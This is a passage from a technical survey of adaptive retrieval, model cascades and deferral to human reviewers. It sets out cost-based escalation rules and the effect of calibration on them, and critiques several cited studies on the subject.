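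Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs. If an error costs 4, a person resolves every unanswered question at a cost of 1, and retrieval is free, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Left to a person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 96 | 507 | 2 | 2,030 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 20 | 24 | 561 | 657 |
| Always three retrievals, then answer | 332 | 273 | 0 | 1,092 |
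| Escalate everything at once | 0 | 0 | 605 | 605 |

The recalibrated policy prevents hundreds of errors, so its loss is much lower than the raw policy's. Escalating every question immediately, without retrieval, would lower the loss further. After three batches, Mistral had the right answer to 332 questions, but the controller returned only 20 right answers.

The answers it did give fell far short of the intended 70% accuracy, probably because three-quarters of the questions used to fit the map came from HotpotQA. Before retrieval, Mistral was right on 39.1% of HotpotQA questions and 10.6% of MuSiQue questions, so a map fitted to both will tend to be overconfident on MuSiQue.

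The extra retrieval helped on HotpotQA. After three batches, Mistral answered 83.0% of the questions correctly, and many more of its answers passed the threshold. The controller gave about 77 more right answers and about 900 fewer wrong ones than it did with raw confidence.

#### Why the map failed after three retrievals

Before retrieval, recalibration lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. The same recalibration map still lowered it after one batch (0.274 to 0.181) and after two (0.273 to 0.167), but raised it after three (0.154 to 0.230). The other two models showed the same pattern, with a smaller reversal.

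Mistral's high stated confidence was more reliable when it had evidence. After three batches of evidence, it stated a confidence of at least 90% for 2,293 of the 2,457 questions. These confidences averaged 0.930, and 78.9% of the answers were right. The calibration map had been fitted on answers given without evidence, where such high confidence was much less reliable, so it lowered the average to 0.557. This turned overconfidence of about 14 percentage points into underconfidence of about 23, and most of these answers fell below the threshold of 0.7. Retrieval itself caused this distribution shift, so the system needs a map fitted on answers from the same stage of retrieval.

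#### The value of the next batch

On average across the models, retrieving a new batch corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 3.6%. Always retrieving three batches therefore produced the most correct answers in all six comparisons, but these averages don't show which questions benefit from retrieval.

HotpotQA also shows why a controller can go wrong by considering only the next batch of passages. Each question has two supporting passages, and Chhikara's method of dividing the passages put one in the first batch and the other in the third, with only distractors in the second. Mistral's accuracy rose from 39.1% without passages to 66.6% after the first batch. It was 66.4% after the second and 83.0% after the third. A controller that retrieved only when the next batch was likely to help would have stopped after the first and missed the gain from the third.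 A real search engine wouldn't follow this pattern, but it can also return a useless set of passages before a useful one.

### Retrieval budgets

A trigger is useful only if it chooses questions better than chance. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, compare a confidence gate with a policy that retrieves for the same share of questions, picked at random. Let $D(q)$ be 1 if retrieval corrects the answer to question $q$, −1 if it spoils it and 0 if it makes no difference. If $S$ is the set of questions for which the gate retrieves, then

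$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{gate}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{random}) = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[q \in S],\, D(q)\bigr).$$

Suppose a gate retrieves for 40% of questions and improves accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, while retrieving for every question would improve overall accuracy by 5 points. Overall accuracy with the gate is then 0.4 × (20 − 5) = 6 points higher than with retrieval for a random 40% of questions. A confidence score used for this gate has to rank questions by their gain from retrieval, which differs from ranking answers by whether they are right.

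Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any gate can improve accuracy when there is no cap on retrieval. A perfect gate is right whenever the answer with retrieval or the answer without it is right. Its accuracy exceeds that of never retrieving by the rescue rate, the share of answers that retrieval corrects, and that of always retrieving by the harm rate, the share that retrieval makes wrong. Its advantage over the better of these two policies is therefore the smaller of the two rates.

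They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using either a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The policies could read zero, one or five passages. The last column gives the gate's advantage over the best fixed or random policy when both could read at most two passages per question on average:

| Model, questions and source | Never retrieve | Always five passages | Rescued | Harmed | Possible gain, no cap | Measured gain |
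|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA, pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 8B, Natural Questions, pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 13.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 9.2 points | 1.0 point |

When passages came from the pools, retrieval rarely did harm, so always retrieving was close to the best possible policy. On the TriviaQA pools, always retrieving beat the gate when it could use two or three passages for every question. On Wikipedia, retrieval corrected many answers and made many others wrong, so there was more room for a gate to improve results. The larger model could already answer more of the questions without retrieval, and always retrieving made its answers worse.

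When retrieval is limited, confidence has a second use. Some questions have to go without evidence, and confidence helps choose which ones, even if retrieval never does harm. When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, the gate performed best in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points.

Confidence was much less useful for deciding how many passages to read than for deciding whether to read any. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence distinguished the answers it corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58. The search engine's similarity scores did better at this step in two of the pools, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61.

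Recalibration changed none of the decisions in the 50 combinations that Dong and colleagues checked, although it reduced the 8B model's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.334 to 0.061. The decisions stayed the same because recalibration kept the probabilities in the same order and each threshold was chosen afterwards on development data. Chhikara kept the threshold at 0.7, which is why recalibration had such large effects in that study.

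The gate also has to first answer every question without retrieval to measure its confidence. For the 8B model on the TriviaQA pool, this took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage took 146. With these timings, a gate that chooses between no retrieval and one passage saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 107/146, or 73%, of the questions. When Dong and colleagues compared policies with equal response times, the 7.5-point advantage under the tight budget became a 6.1-point deficit. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the gate skipped most retrievals, the 8B model kept a 4.4-point advantage at the two-passage limit.

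### When confidence cannot rank the questions

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical benchmarks. MedQA contains questions from the US licensing exam, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten options each:

| Benchmark | Without retrieval | Always retrieving | Change | AUROC of confidence | Helped / harmed |
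|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 points | 0.781 | 23 / 17 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 points | 0.891 | 11 / 13 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 points | 0.506 | 66 / 13 |

Retrieval helped most on MedXpertQA, where confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. She et al. describe confidence with a high AUROC as "well calibrated", but AUROC measures ranking, so the problem on MedXpertQA is poor ranking. They themselves conclude that the signal is absent, not miscalibrated. They tried five corrections, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. With all five, the best threshold was the one that always triggered retrieval.

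Better confidence estimates would have helped less than the contrast suggests. Retrieval harmed only 13 of the 500 answers on MedXpertQA, so even a perfect gate would have beaten always retrieving by only 2.6 points. The corresponding limits are 3.4 points on MedQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. (The counts don't quite match the accuracies in the table.)

The paper's figures for the gate itself are less reliable. It reports that most signals reach 17.5% accuracy at the best threshold on a subset of 200 questions. But the highest threshold always retrieves, and always retrieving scored 27.0% on that subset. The 17.5% must therefore come from a worse threshold, and it exaggerates the harm from using a gate.

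Five larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, answered 30.5% to 57.5% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly without retrieval, with AUROCs from 0.408 to 0.614. Ranking was weak in these newer models too. Because She and colleagues do not report retrieval gains for them, it is unclear whether retrieval would also help them most on the hardest questions.

Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, report two further failures, judged by criteria set before the experiments. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about a company-style document collection. Their first method used confidence and other signals to select questions for further training. It was required to beat both no further training and training on randomly selected questions, and it didn't meet that requirement on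 any of the four model families. After they corrected a faulty prompt for one model, the method beat random selection on that model but still didn't clearly beat no further training.

The second method chose between the model's own knowledge, retrieval and abstention. On a collection of scientific documents, it answered 80.9% of the questions with 72.5% accuracy, while always retrieving gave 80.6% accuracy on all of them. The confidence signal was informative, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.81. But only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions had a right answer from the model's memory and a wrong one after retrieval, so choosing between the two could have raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point over always retrieving. Lee and colleagues generated the questions from the passages, which strongly favours retrieval, so their results don't show whether confidence is useful when the documents often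 lack the answer.

### Training a better trigger

A model's training affects how well its confidence ranks questions and how precisely a threshold can control retrieval. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used TriviaQA to compare the standard Qwen3-4B, whose training ended with reinforcement learning, with a version that had received additional supervised training on example answers and judgements of whether answers were correct. They measured confidence with a form of P(True), in which each model judges its own answer.

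At similar retrieval rates, the supervised version gained more accuracy per search. It gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19.4% of questions, or 0.43 points per percentage point of retrieval. The standard version gained 9.1 points by retrieving for 25.0%, or 0.36 per percentage point. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised version retrieved for 57.6% of questions and obtained 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving.

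Retrieval also varied more smoothly with the threshold in the supervised version, rising from 1.6% to 83.5% of questions as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In the standard version, it rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. A team using the standard version could hardly adjust its retrieval rate with ordinary thresholds, but it could still retrieve for a fixed share of the least confident questions if the extreme scores weren't tied.

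The retrieval test does not cleanly compare supervised and reinforcement training, because Xie and colleagues left out a third version, which they had trained by reinforcement on the same data as the supervised one. On TriviaQA questions without context, extra training raised AUROC from the standard version's 0.829 to 0.869 with reinforcement and 0.908 with supervised training. The supervised version was also slightly less accurate than the standard version without retrieval (52.5% against 54.2%), which left more errors for retrieval to correct.

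Reinforcement learning can train a model to state well-calibrated confidence if the reward depends on how accurate that confidence is. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence $p$ and rewarded it with $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This reward is a proper scoring rule like the ones in the previous section, and training with it lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.036 on five sets of factual questions.

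They trained a second version to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, while there was still time to search. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned 0 with one. If the chance of being right is $q$ and the marker doesn't change the answer, writing it has the higher expected reward when

$$3.5\,q > 5q - 2(1-q),$$

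which means when $q$ is below about 57%. The rewards therefore build in a threshold, and changing it would require new training. A small network that read the model's internal state then decided which markers should trigger a search. The combination triggered retrieval for 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training, and 83.2% of its triggers fell on wrong answers.

In a test with 2,500 questions, the untrained model answered 25.9% correctly without retrieval and 28.4% when it always retrieved. The version trained to state its confidence answered 41.6% correctly and retrieved for 48.1% of questions, while the version with the marker answered 40.9% correctly and retrieved for 61.4%. Checking every token made FLARE retrieve for 99.0% of questions, and it scored 20.8%.

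Better decisions about when to retrieve can't explain all of this improvement. On Natural Questions, the version with trained confidence scored 52.4% and retrieved for 25.0% of questions, while the untrained model scored 29.2% without retrieval. If training had changed only when the model retrieved, 93% of the searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though always retrieving lowered the untrained model's score to 25.4%. Training probably also improved the model's answers or its use of the retrieved passages. Testing the trained versions with retrieval always on and always off would separate these effects.

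### Choosing between always, never and selective retrieval

A team can choose a policy by answering a labelled sample of its own questions with and without retrieval, then counting how many answers retrieval corrects and how many it makes wrong. If retrieval rarely causes errors and the budget covers a search for every question, the team should always retrieve, and test whether two or three passages work better than a larger number. If retrieval corrects too few answers to justify the searches, the team should never retrieve. A gate, which decides whether to retrieve for each question, is worth testing when corrections and new errors are both common, or when the budget can't cover every question.

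The gate then has to beat a policy that retrieves at random, at the same rate, on questions not used to choose the gate's threshold. The comparison should include the time spent measuring confidence. If low confidence doesn't identify the questions that benefit from retrieval, recalibration is unlikely to help, and the better of the two fixed policies is the safer choice until the team finds another signal. A system that can also escalate should compare the expected loss from searching first with that from going straight to a person.

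Four hundred labelled questions are often enough to choose a retrieval policy when one is clearly best, but not when the options perform about equally well. Dong and colleagues drew 200 samples of this size in each setting and used each sample to pick the fastest policy with accuracy within one percentage point of the best fixed policy. On the TriviaQA pool, 98% of the samples led to the same choice as the full data, which was to always read five passages. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the 8B model did about equally well with and without retrieval, only 17% of the samples matched the full-data choice. A stricter rule that allowed for sampling error raised this to 34%. It also reduced the share of samples that led to a policy more than one point less accurate than the best fixed one, from 56% to 10%.

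For medical questions in an untested domain, She and colleagues recommend retrieving by default. That recommendation fits their specialist benchmark, where retrieval helped five times as many answers as it harmed. But the same default would have lowered the score of Dong and colleagues' 32B model by 6.6 points on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, so even a default should be checked against answers without retrieval.

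## When to pass a case to a stronger model

A system with low confidence in its answer can retrieve documents or pass the case to a stronger model. The earlier escalation threshold applies when the recipient is always right. But a stronger model also makes mistakes, often on the same cases as the first, so the decision to escalate depends on both models' chances of being right.

### The cascade rule

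Let $p_1$ be the first model's probability of being right about a case, $p_2$ the stronger model's, $c_w$ the cost of an error and $c_2$ the cost of calling the stronger model. Keeping the first answer has an expected cost of $(1-p_1)\,c_w$, and escalating has an expected cost of $c_2 + (1-p_2)\,c_w$. Escalating is cheaper when

$$p_2 - p_1 > \frac{c_2}{c_w}.$$

The rule leaves out the cost of running the first model because that model has already run. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected cost. If the stronger model is always right, the rule becomes the earlier threshold, $1 - c_2/c_w$.

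Suppose an error costs 4 and a call to the stronger model costs 0.20, so that escalating pays only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A support system receives 100 tickets of each of three kinds:

| Ticket | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Cost if kept | Cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Complicated billing dispute | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
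| Complaint that names no product | 0.25 | 0.27 | 3.00 | 3.12 |

The system is least confident about the complaints that name no product, but it shouldn't escalate them, because the stronger model would also have to guess without the missing information. If the budget covers 100 calls, escalating the least confident tickets uses all of them on these complaints. The total cost is then 512, compared with 500 for never escalating and 400 for escalating the billing disputes. Any threshold on $p_1$ that escalates the disputes also escalates the complaints. Recalibration can't help, because these probabilities are already correct.

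### When the first model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on $p_1$ works as well as the full rule if $p_1$ and $p_1 - p_2$ put the cases in the same order. The orders match if the stronger model is equally likely to be right about every case, even if it is far from perfect. They also match if $p_2$ rises with $p_1$ but more slowly.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition fails, using image classifiers:

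- The second model was a specialist trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but few of the others. Low confidence sent it many images of other things, on which it did badly.
- Some classes had random labels, so neither model could predict them. Low confidence sent these images to the second model for nothing.
- Some classes were rare in training but as common as the others in testing, and the larger model coped with them better.

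In all three, a small network trained to use the first model's probabilities to predict the benefit of escalating did better than a confidence threshold. With an ordinary second model, the network did little or no better than the threshold. It could also overfit its training cases.

For language models, even estimating $p_1$ is harder. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found that escalating based on the probability of the whole answer tends to send long answers to the stronger model whatever their quality, while using the average log-probability per token can overcorrect and send short ones. A rule trained on the distribution of token probabilities within each answer gave the most consistent results. They tested FLAN-T5 models, which are far behind current ones.

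*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares scores trained to predict the benefit of escalation with scores that reflect only the first model's confidence. The comparison used cascades built from eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks. The best benefit score did between 0.43 percentage points worse and 0.65 points better than the best confidence score, so confidence was nearly sufficient for deciding when to escalate with these models.

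#### A larger model that spoiled more answers than it corrected

The condition for passing a case to a larger model can fail badly when that model isn't better at the task. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomized trials and decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The small model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.017. Gemma 4 31B, which wasn't trained on the task, answered 87.5% correctly. It correctly answered 37 of the questions the small model missed, but missed 100 that the small model got right.

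| Share passed to Gemma | Accuracy, least confident first | Accuracy, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Passing the 121 lowest-confidence questions to the stronger model gained eight right answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Passing the next 122 lost 20 right answers. Beyond that, choosing questions by confidence was worse than choosing at random, because a random choice includes more easy questions that both models answer correctly.

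The small model's confidence was a good guide to its mistakes. Only 2.6% of its most confident 80% of answers were wrong. But on the remaining 243 questions, it still got 179 right, while Gemma got 167. Choosing perfectly which questions to pass to Gemma would have given 95.7% accuracy, but a rule trained on validation data did no better than using confidence. Gemma also cost about eight times as much per question. Li released the small model without a cascade.

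### Thresholds carried from one workload to another

Even where confidence ranks the cases well, miscalibration changes how many of them cross a fixed threshold. Suppose the system in the running example can call a stronger model that is right 95% of the time in every group. If an error costs 4 and a call costs 0.80, the system should escalate when $p_1$ is below 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A team that carries this threshold to workloads with biased confidence gets these results for 1,000 cases:

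| | Calibrated | +0.20 | −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the stronger model | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Cost of calls | 240 | 80 | 480 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Total cost | 620 | 740 | 680 |

Overconfidence reduces spending on calls to the stronger model but lowers accuracy. Underconfidence doubles the spending and raises accuracy, so a team that tracks only accuracy would mistake it for an improvement. The extra calls aren't worth their price, because each one on the 80% group costs 0.80 and prevents errors worth 0.60.

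Tuning a threshold on one workload compensates for the bias there without removing it, and the same threshold can work badly on other workloads. If the team applies the overconfident workload's corrected threshold of 0.95 to the calibrated workload, it makes 600 calls instead of 300.

Small models' calibration differs enough to affect which cases are escalated. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, asked three small models to grade 2,100 points in students' conversations about mathematics and to state their confidence. GPT-5.4-nano was right 88.2% of the time and its confidence averaged about 82%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 89.5% of the time and its confidence averaged about 99%. Escalating every answer with confidence below 0.90 would therefore pass on many of the first model's answers and very few of the second's.

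Gemini's confidence scores also ranked its answers poorly. They took only three different values and had an AUROC of 0.678, and no threshold brought its cascade close to the larger model's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857. Its cascade with Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa (agreement with human graders, corrected for chance) of 0.802, between Haiku's 0.783 and Opus's 0.819, and cost 76% less than using Opus alone.

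A model can be underconfident even when users expect it to be overconfident. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a small decision model whose documentation includes a warning about overconfidence. Its accuracy, measured against another model's labels, was 21 points above its average confidence. A user who raised the confidence threshold as a precaution would have sent even more cases to the stronger model unnecessarily. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.204 to 0.037 on new cases.

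A threshold set on one dataset can fail completely on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that thresholds set on MMLU-Pro accepted no answers from Qwen and Gemma models on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test. A cascade using these thresholds would have sent every question to the larger model.

### Whether calibration made UCCI cheaper

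*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) argues that calibration is the part of a cascade most worth engineering. The evidence comes from 75,000 search queries in a photo management system, half of them used for testing. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture. A 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.847, and a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.932 but took three times as long.

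UCCI works in three steps:

1. It measures the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the small model's output, averages the gaps and subtracts the result from 1 to get an uncertainty $u$.
2. It converts $u$ into a probability of error, $g(u)$, by isotonic regression.
3. It escalates when $g(u)$ exceeds a threshold, chosen on validation data as the cheapest one that reaches the target accuracy.

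Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03. At an F1 score of 0.91, UCCI cost 2.08 times as much as the small model, compared with 3.02 times for always using the large one, a saving of 31%. Three other routing methods cost 2.18 to 2.31 times as much as the small model at the same F1 score.

These results don't show that calibration produced the saving. Because $g$ never decreases, the condition $g(u) > \theta$ is the same as a threshold on $u$. A team could therefore make all the same decisions by searching the same validation data for the best threshold on the raw score, as the earlier invariance proof implies. The only difference is that isotonic regression creates ties, which leave fewer thresholds to choose from.

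The methods in the comparison differed in other ways. One baseline used a different signal, the entropy of the token probabilities. Another tuned a threshold on a confidence score that the paper doesn't define. The third, a conformal method, used the same raw $u$ as UCCI but chose its threshold by a different criterion. It cost 2.18, which implies that it escalated about 5% more of the queries. Since the two methods didn't escalate the same queries, their accuracies probably differed too, but by too little to show after rounding. The paper reports only the ECE, not the cost, for uncalibrated routing with UCCI's own signal.

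*AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of three models at Walmart that judged how relevant products were to search queries, at half the cost of using the largest model alone. Calibrating each model with a single isotonic map cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.012, but accuracy rose only from 88.2% to 88.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Using a separate map for each predicted class, which can reorder cases, raised accuracy to 89.1%, even though the ECE was slightly higher than with a single map, at 0.017.

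UCCI's 31% saving also leaves out part of the cost. For an escalated query, Kotte counts only the cost of the large model, but the small model has to run first to produce $u$. Gupta and colleagues count both. The published costs imply that UCCI escalated about 53% of queries. Including the small model's run on those queries raises the cost from 2.08 to about 2.61 and lowers the saving to about 13%.

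Calibration is still useful here because it lets a team express the threshold as a probability of error. The team can then set the threshold from its costs and compare it across workloads, provided that it recalibrates for each one.

### Adding a third model

For each spending limit, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Cascades of two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models improved on two in only 17 of 135 comparisons, by at most 0.43 points.

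Longer cascades have more thresholds to fit, so overfitting explains part of this result. The rest depends on what the confidence score measures. For a cascade of two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, Bouchard proves that the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) - a_2(1-a_2)\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

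$\mathrm{AUROC}_1$ measures how well the first model's confidence predicts whether that model is right, and $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ measures how well the same confidence predicts whether the second model is right. With accuracies of 70% and 85% and an $\mathrm{AUROC}_1$ of 0.80, the gain is 6.3 points if the confidence doesn't predict whether the second model is right ($\mathrm{AUROC}_2 = 0.5$). If $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ is 0.75, the gain drops to 3.1 points, because many of the escalated questions are too hard for both models.

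Bouchard tested this explanation with simulated confidence scores that predicted their own model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. When the simulated scores reflected only that model's correctness, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard the question was for the other models, the gain disappeared, although the AUROC was still 0.9. On the MATH and SimpleQA benchmarks, escalation at the first stage could then be worse than random. A team choosing a confidence score for a cascade should therefore also check how well the score predicts the next model's errors.

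### Conformal cascades

Conformal methods set the escalation rule from labelled cases without treating the confidence scores as probabilities. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, apply one to multiple-choice questions. Each model answers a question 16 times, and an option's score is the share of samples that did not choose it. The method then works as follows:

1. For each model, it computes the score of the right option on $n$ labelled questions and sorts these scores from lowest to highest.
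2. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it takes the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 questions and $\alpha = 0.10$, this is the 900th score.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option that scores no higher than the threshold. If exactly one remains, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise the question goes to the next model.

Suppose the 16 samples contain A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, and 0.94 for C and D. With a threshold of 0.50, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. At 0.80, B also remains, so the question goes to the next model. A stricter error target raises the threshold, so the cascade escalates more questions (the paper's own example mistakenly reverses this relationship).

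The method keeps the right option with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, by the same argument as for the fire detectors' cut-offs, which uses only the order of the scores. A cascade of $K$ models therefore accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most $K\alpha$. With two models, a team would set $\alpha$ to 0.05 to keep this probability at or below 10%.

This guarantee is narrower than it may seem:

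- It counts accepted errors as a share of all questions. If the cascade accepts only 30% of questions, a limit of 10% allows a third of the accepted answers to be wrong.
- It holds on average over questions like the labelled ones, so it may fail for a particular subject or after a distribution shift.
- It doesn't cover questions on which the last model also leaves several options. The cascade still answers these, with the most frequent option.

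With $\alpha = 0.10$, the cascade kept the small Llama model's answers to 95.6% of questions on an easy reading test but to none on MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, where it ran both models on every question. Dou and colleagues report higher accuracy than simpler cascades in 49 of 72 comparisons. However, they used the test questions to pick the best settings for both methods, so the results don't show how well settings chosen in advance would do.

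*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the factor $K$ by giving each model a share of the total error budget. A model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong has an error rate of 20% on the questions it accepts, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget. These contributions add up to the total risk, so a separate check on each model shows which one exceeds its share. If any model fails its check, the system switches to a fallback.

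Their main results use an error budget of 45%, which is very loose. The smallest model alone got only 25% of the MMLU questions wrong, so a system that accepted all its answers would have stayed within the budget. Answers from the fallback count as error-free, so a cascade could also meet the budget by sending every question to the fallback. In both methods, escalation still depends only on the current model's scores, so both would escalate the complaint that names no product, even though the next model is hardly more likely to resolve it.

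## When to pass a case to a person

People make mistakes too, so passing a case to a person follows the same rule as passing it to a stronger model. If $p$ is the model's probability of being right about a case, $q$ the person's, $c_w$ the cost of an error and $c_\ell$ the cost of a review, escalating is cheaper when

$$q - p > \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

The system should therefore escalate when its confidence is below $q - c_\ell/c_w$. This equals the earlier threshold of $1 - c_\ell/c_w$ when the reviewer is always right.

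### Keeping cases that a person would handle better

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 insurance claims a confidence of 0.85 but is right about only 70% of them. A claims handler would get 80% right. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, a review is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. That happens when the model's actual chance of being right is below 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

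| | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors | Cost implied by the confidence | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the claims | 150 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Pass them all to the handler | 200 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The system keeps every claim because its confidence of 0.85 is above the threshold, and keeping them costs 1,000 more than passing them to the handler. Recalibration would lower the confidence to 0.70, and the system would pass the claims on. But if an error costs 4 and a review costs 1, as in the running example, the system should keep the claims even though the handler is more accurate. The handler's advantage of 10 percentage points is worth only 0.40 per claim, which is less than the cost of a review.

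A wrong estimate of the handlers' accuracy also shifts the threshold. If the team assumes that handlers never make mistakes, the threshold rises to 0.95. The system would then send handlers, who are right 80% of the time, claims that the model gets right 90% of the time. The assumption that reviewers make no mistakes is common. For example, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets an escalation rule for content moderation from the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a review, with no separate cost for moderators' mistakes.

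*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates imperfect reviewers in an environmental case study. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Reviewers with 95% accuracy raised this to 93.6%, but reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. To improve the result, reviewers had to be right more than 93.05% of the time, which was the model's accuracy on the cases it escalated. The model was therefore no worse on those cases than on the rest, probably because the rule gives great weight to serious misses and escalates some cases that the model is likely to get right.

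*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends estimating the quality of the person's decisions as well as the model's, and counting the delay of a handover as a disadvantage. Estimating $q$ is difficult in a running system. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that feedback from people arrives late and covers only some cases. A team that escalates only hard cases never learns how well its reviewers would do on the others. It could find out by also sending the reviewers a small random sample of cases.

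### Learning to defer

People are better at some cases than others, and a single threshold on the model's confidence ignores this. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Their method, learning to defer, trains a model on records that include the person's decisions and minimizes the loss of the whole system:

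$$\sum_i \bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat{y}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i,m_i)\bigr].$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the system escalates case $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $m_i$ is the person's answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the loss from a mistake. If the person's loss is the same in every case, this becomes ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used a second network to simulate a judge and made it unreliable by flipping 30% of its decisions about defendants younger than average. The deferring model learned to pass more of the older defendants to the judge and fewer of the younger ones. Together, the model and the judge were more accurate than either alone. But the simulated judge's input also included whether each defendant had gone on to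 reoffend violently, which partly reveals the answer and which no real judge could know.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) extended the approach to any number of classes. When reviews are free, the best rule is to escalate whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. A team could train a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then compare the classifier's confidence in its answer with the second model's confidence that the expert will be right. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this gives the right decisions.

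A small classifier trained on its own, however, wastes capacity on cases that the expert will handle. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. The classifier does badly on both groups when it is trained on all the cases, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the group where the expert needs help.

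### Estimates of the expert's accuracy above 1

To train both parts together, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each of the $K$ classes and an extra output for deferral. A softmax turns them into shares $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and $s_\perp$ that add up to 1. For a case with right answer $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the loss is

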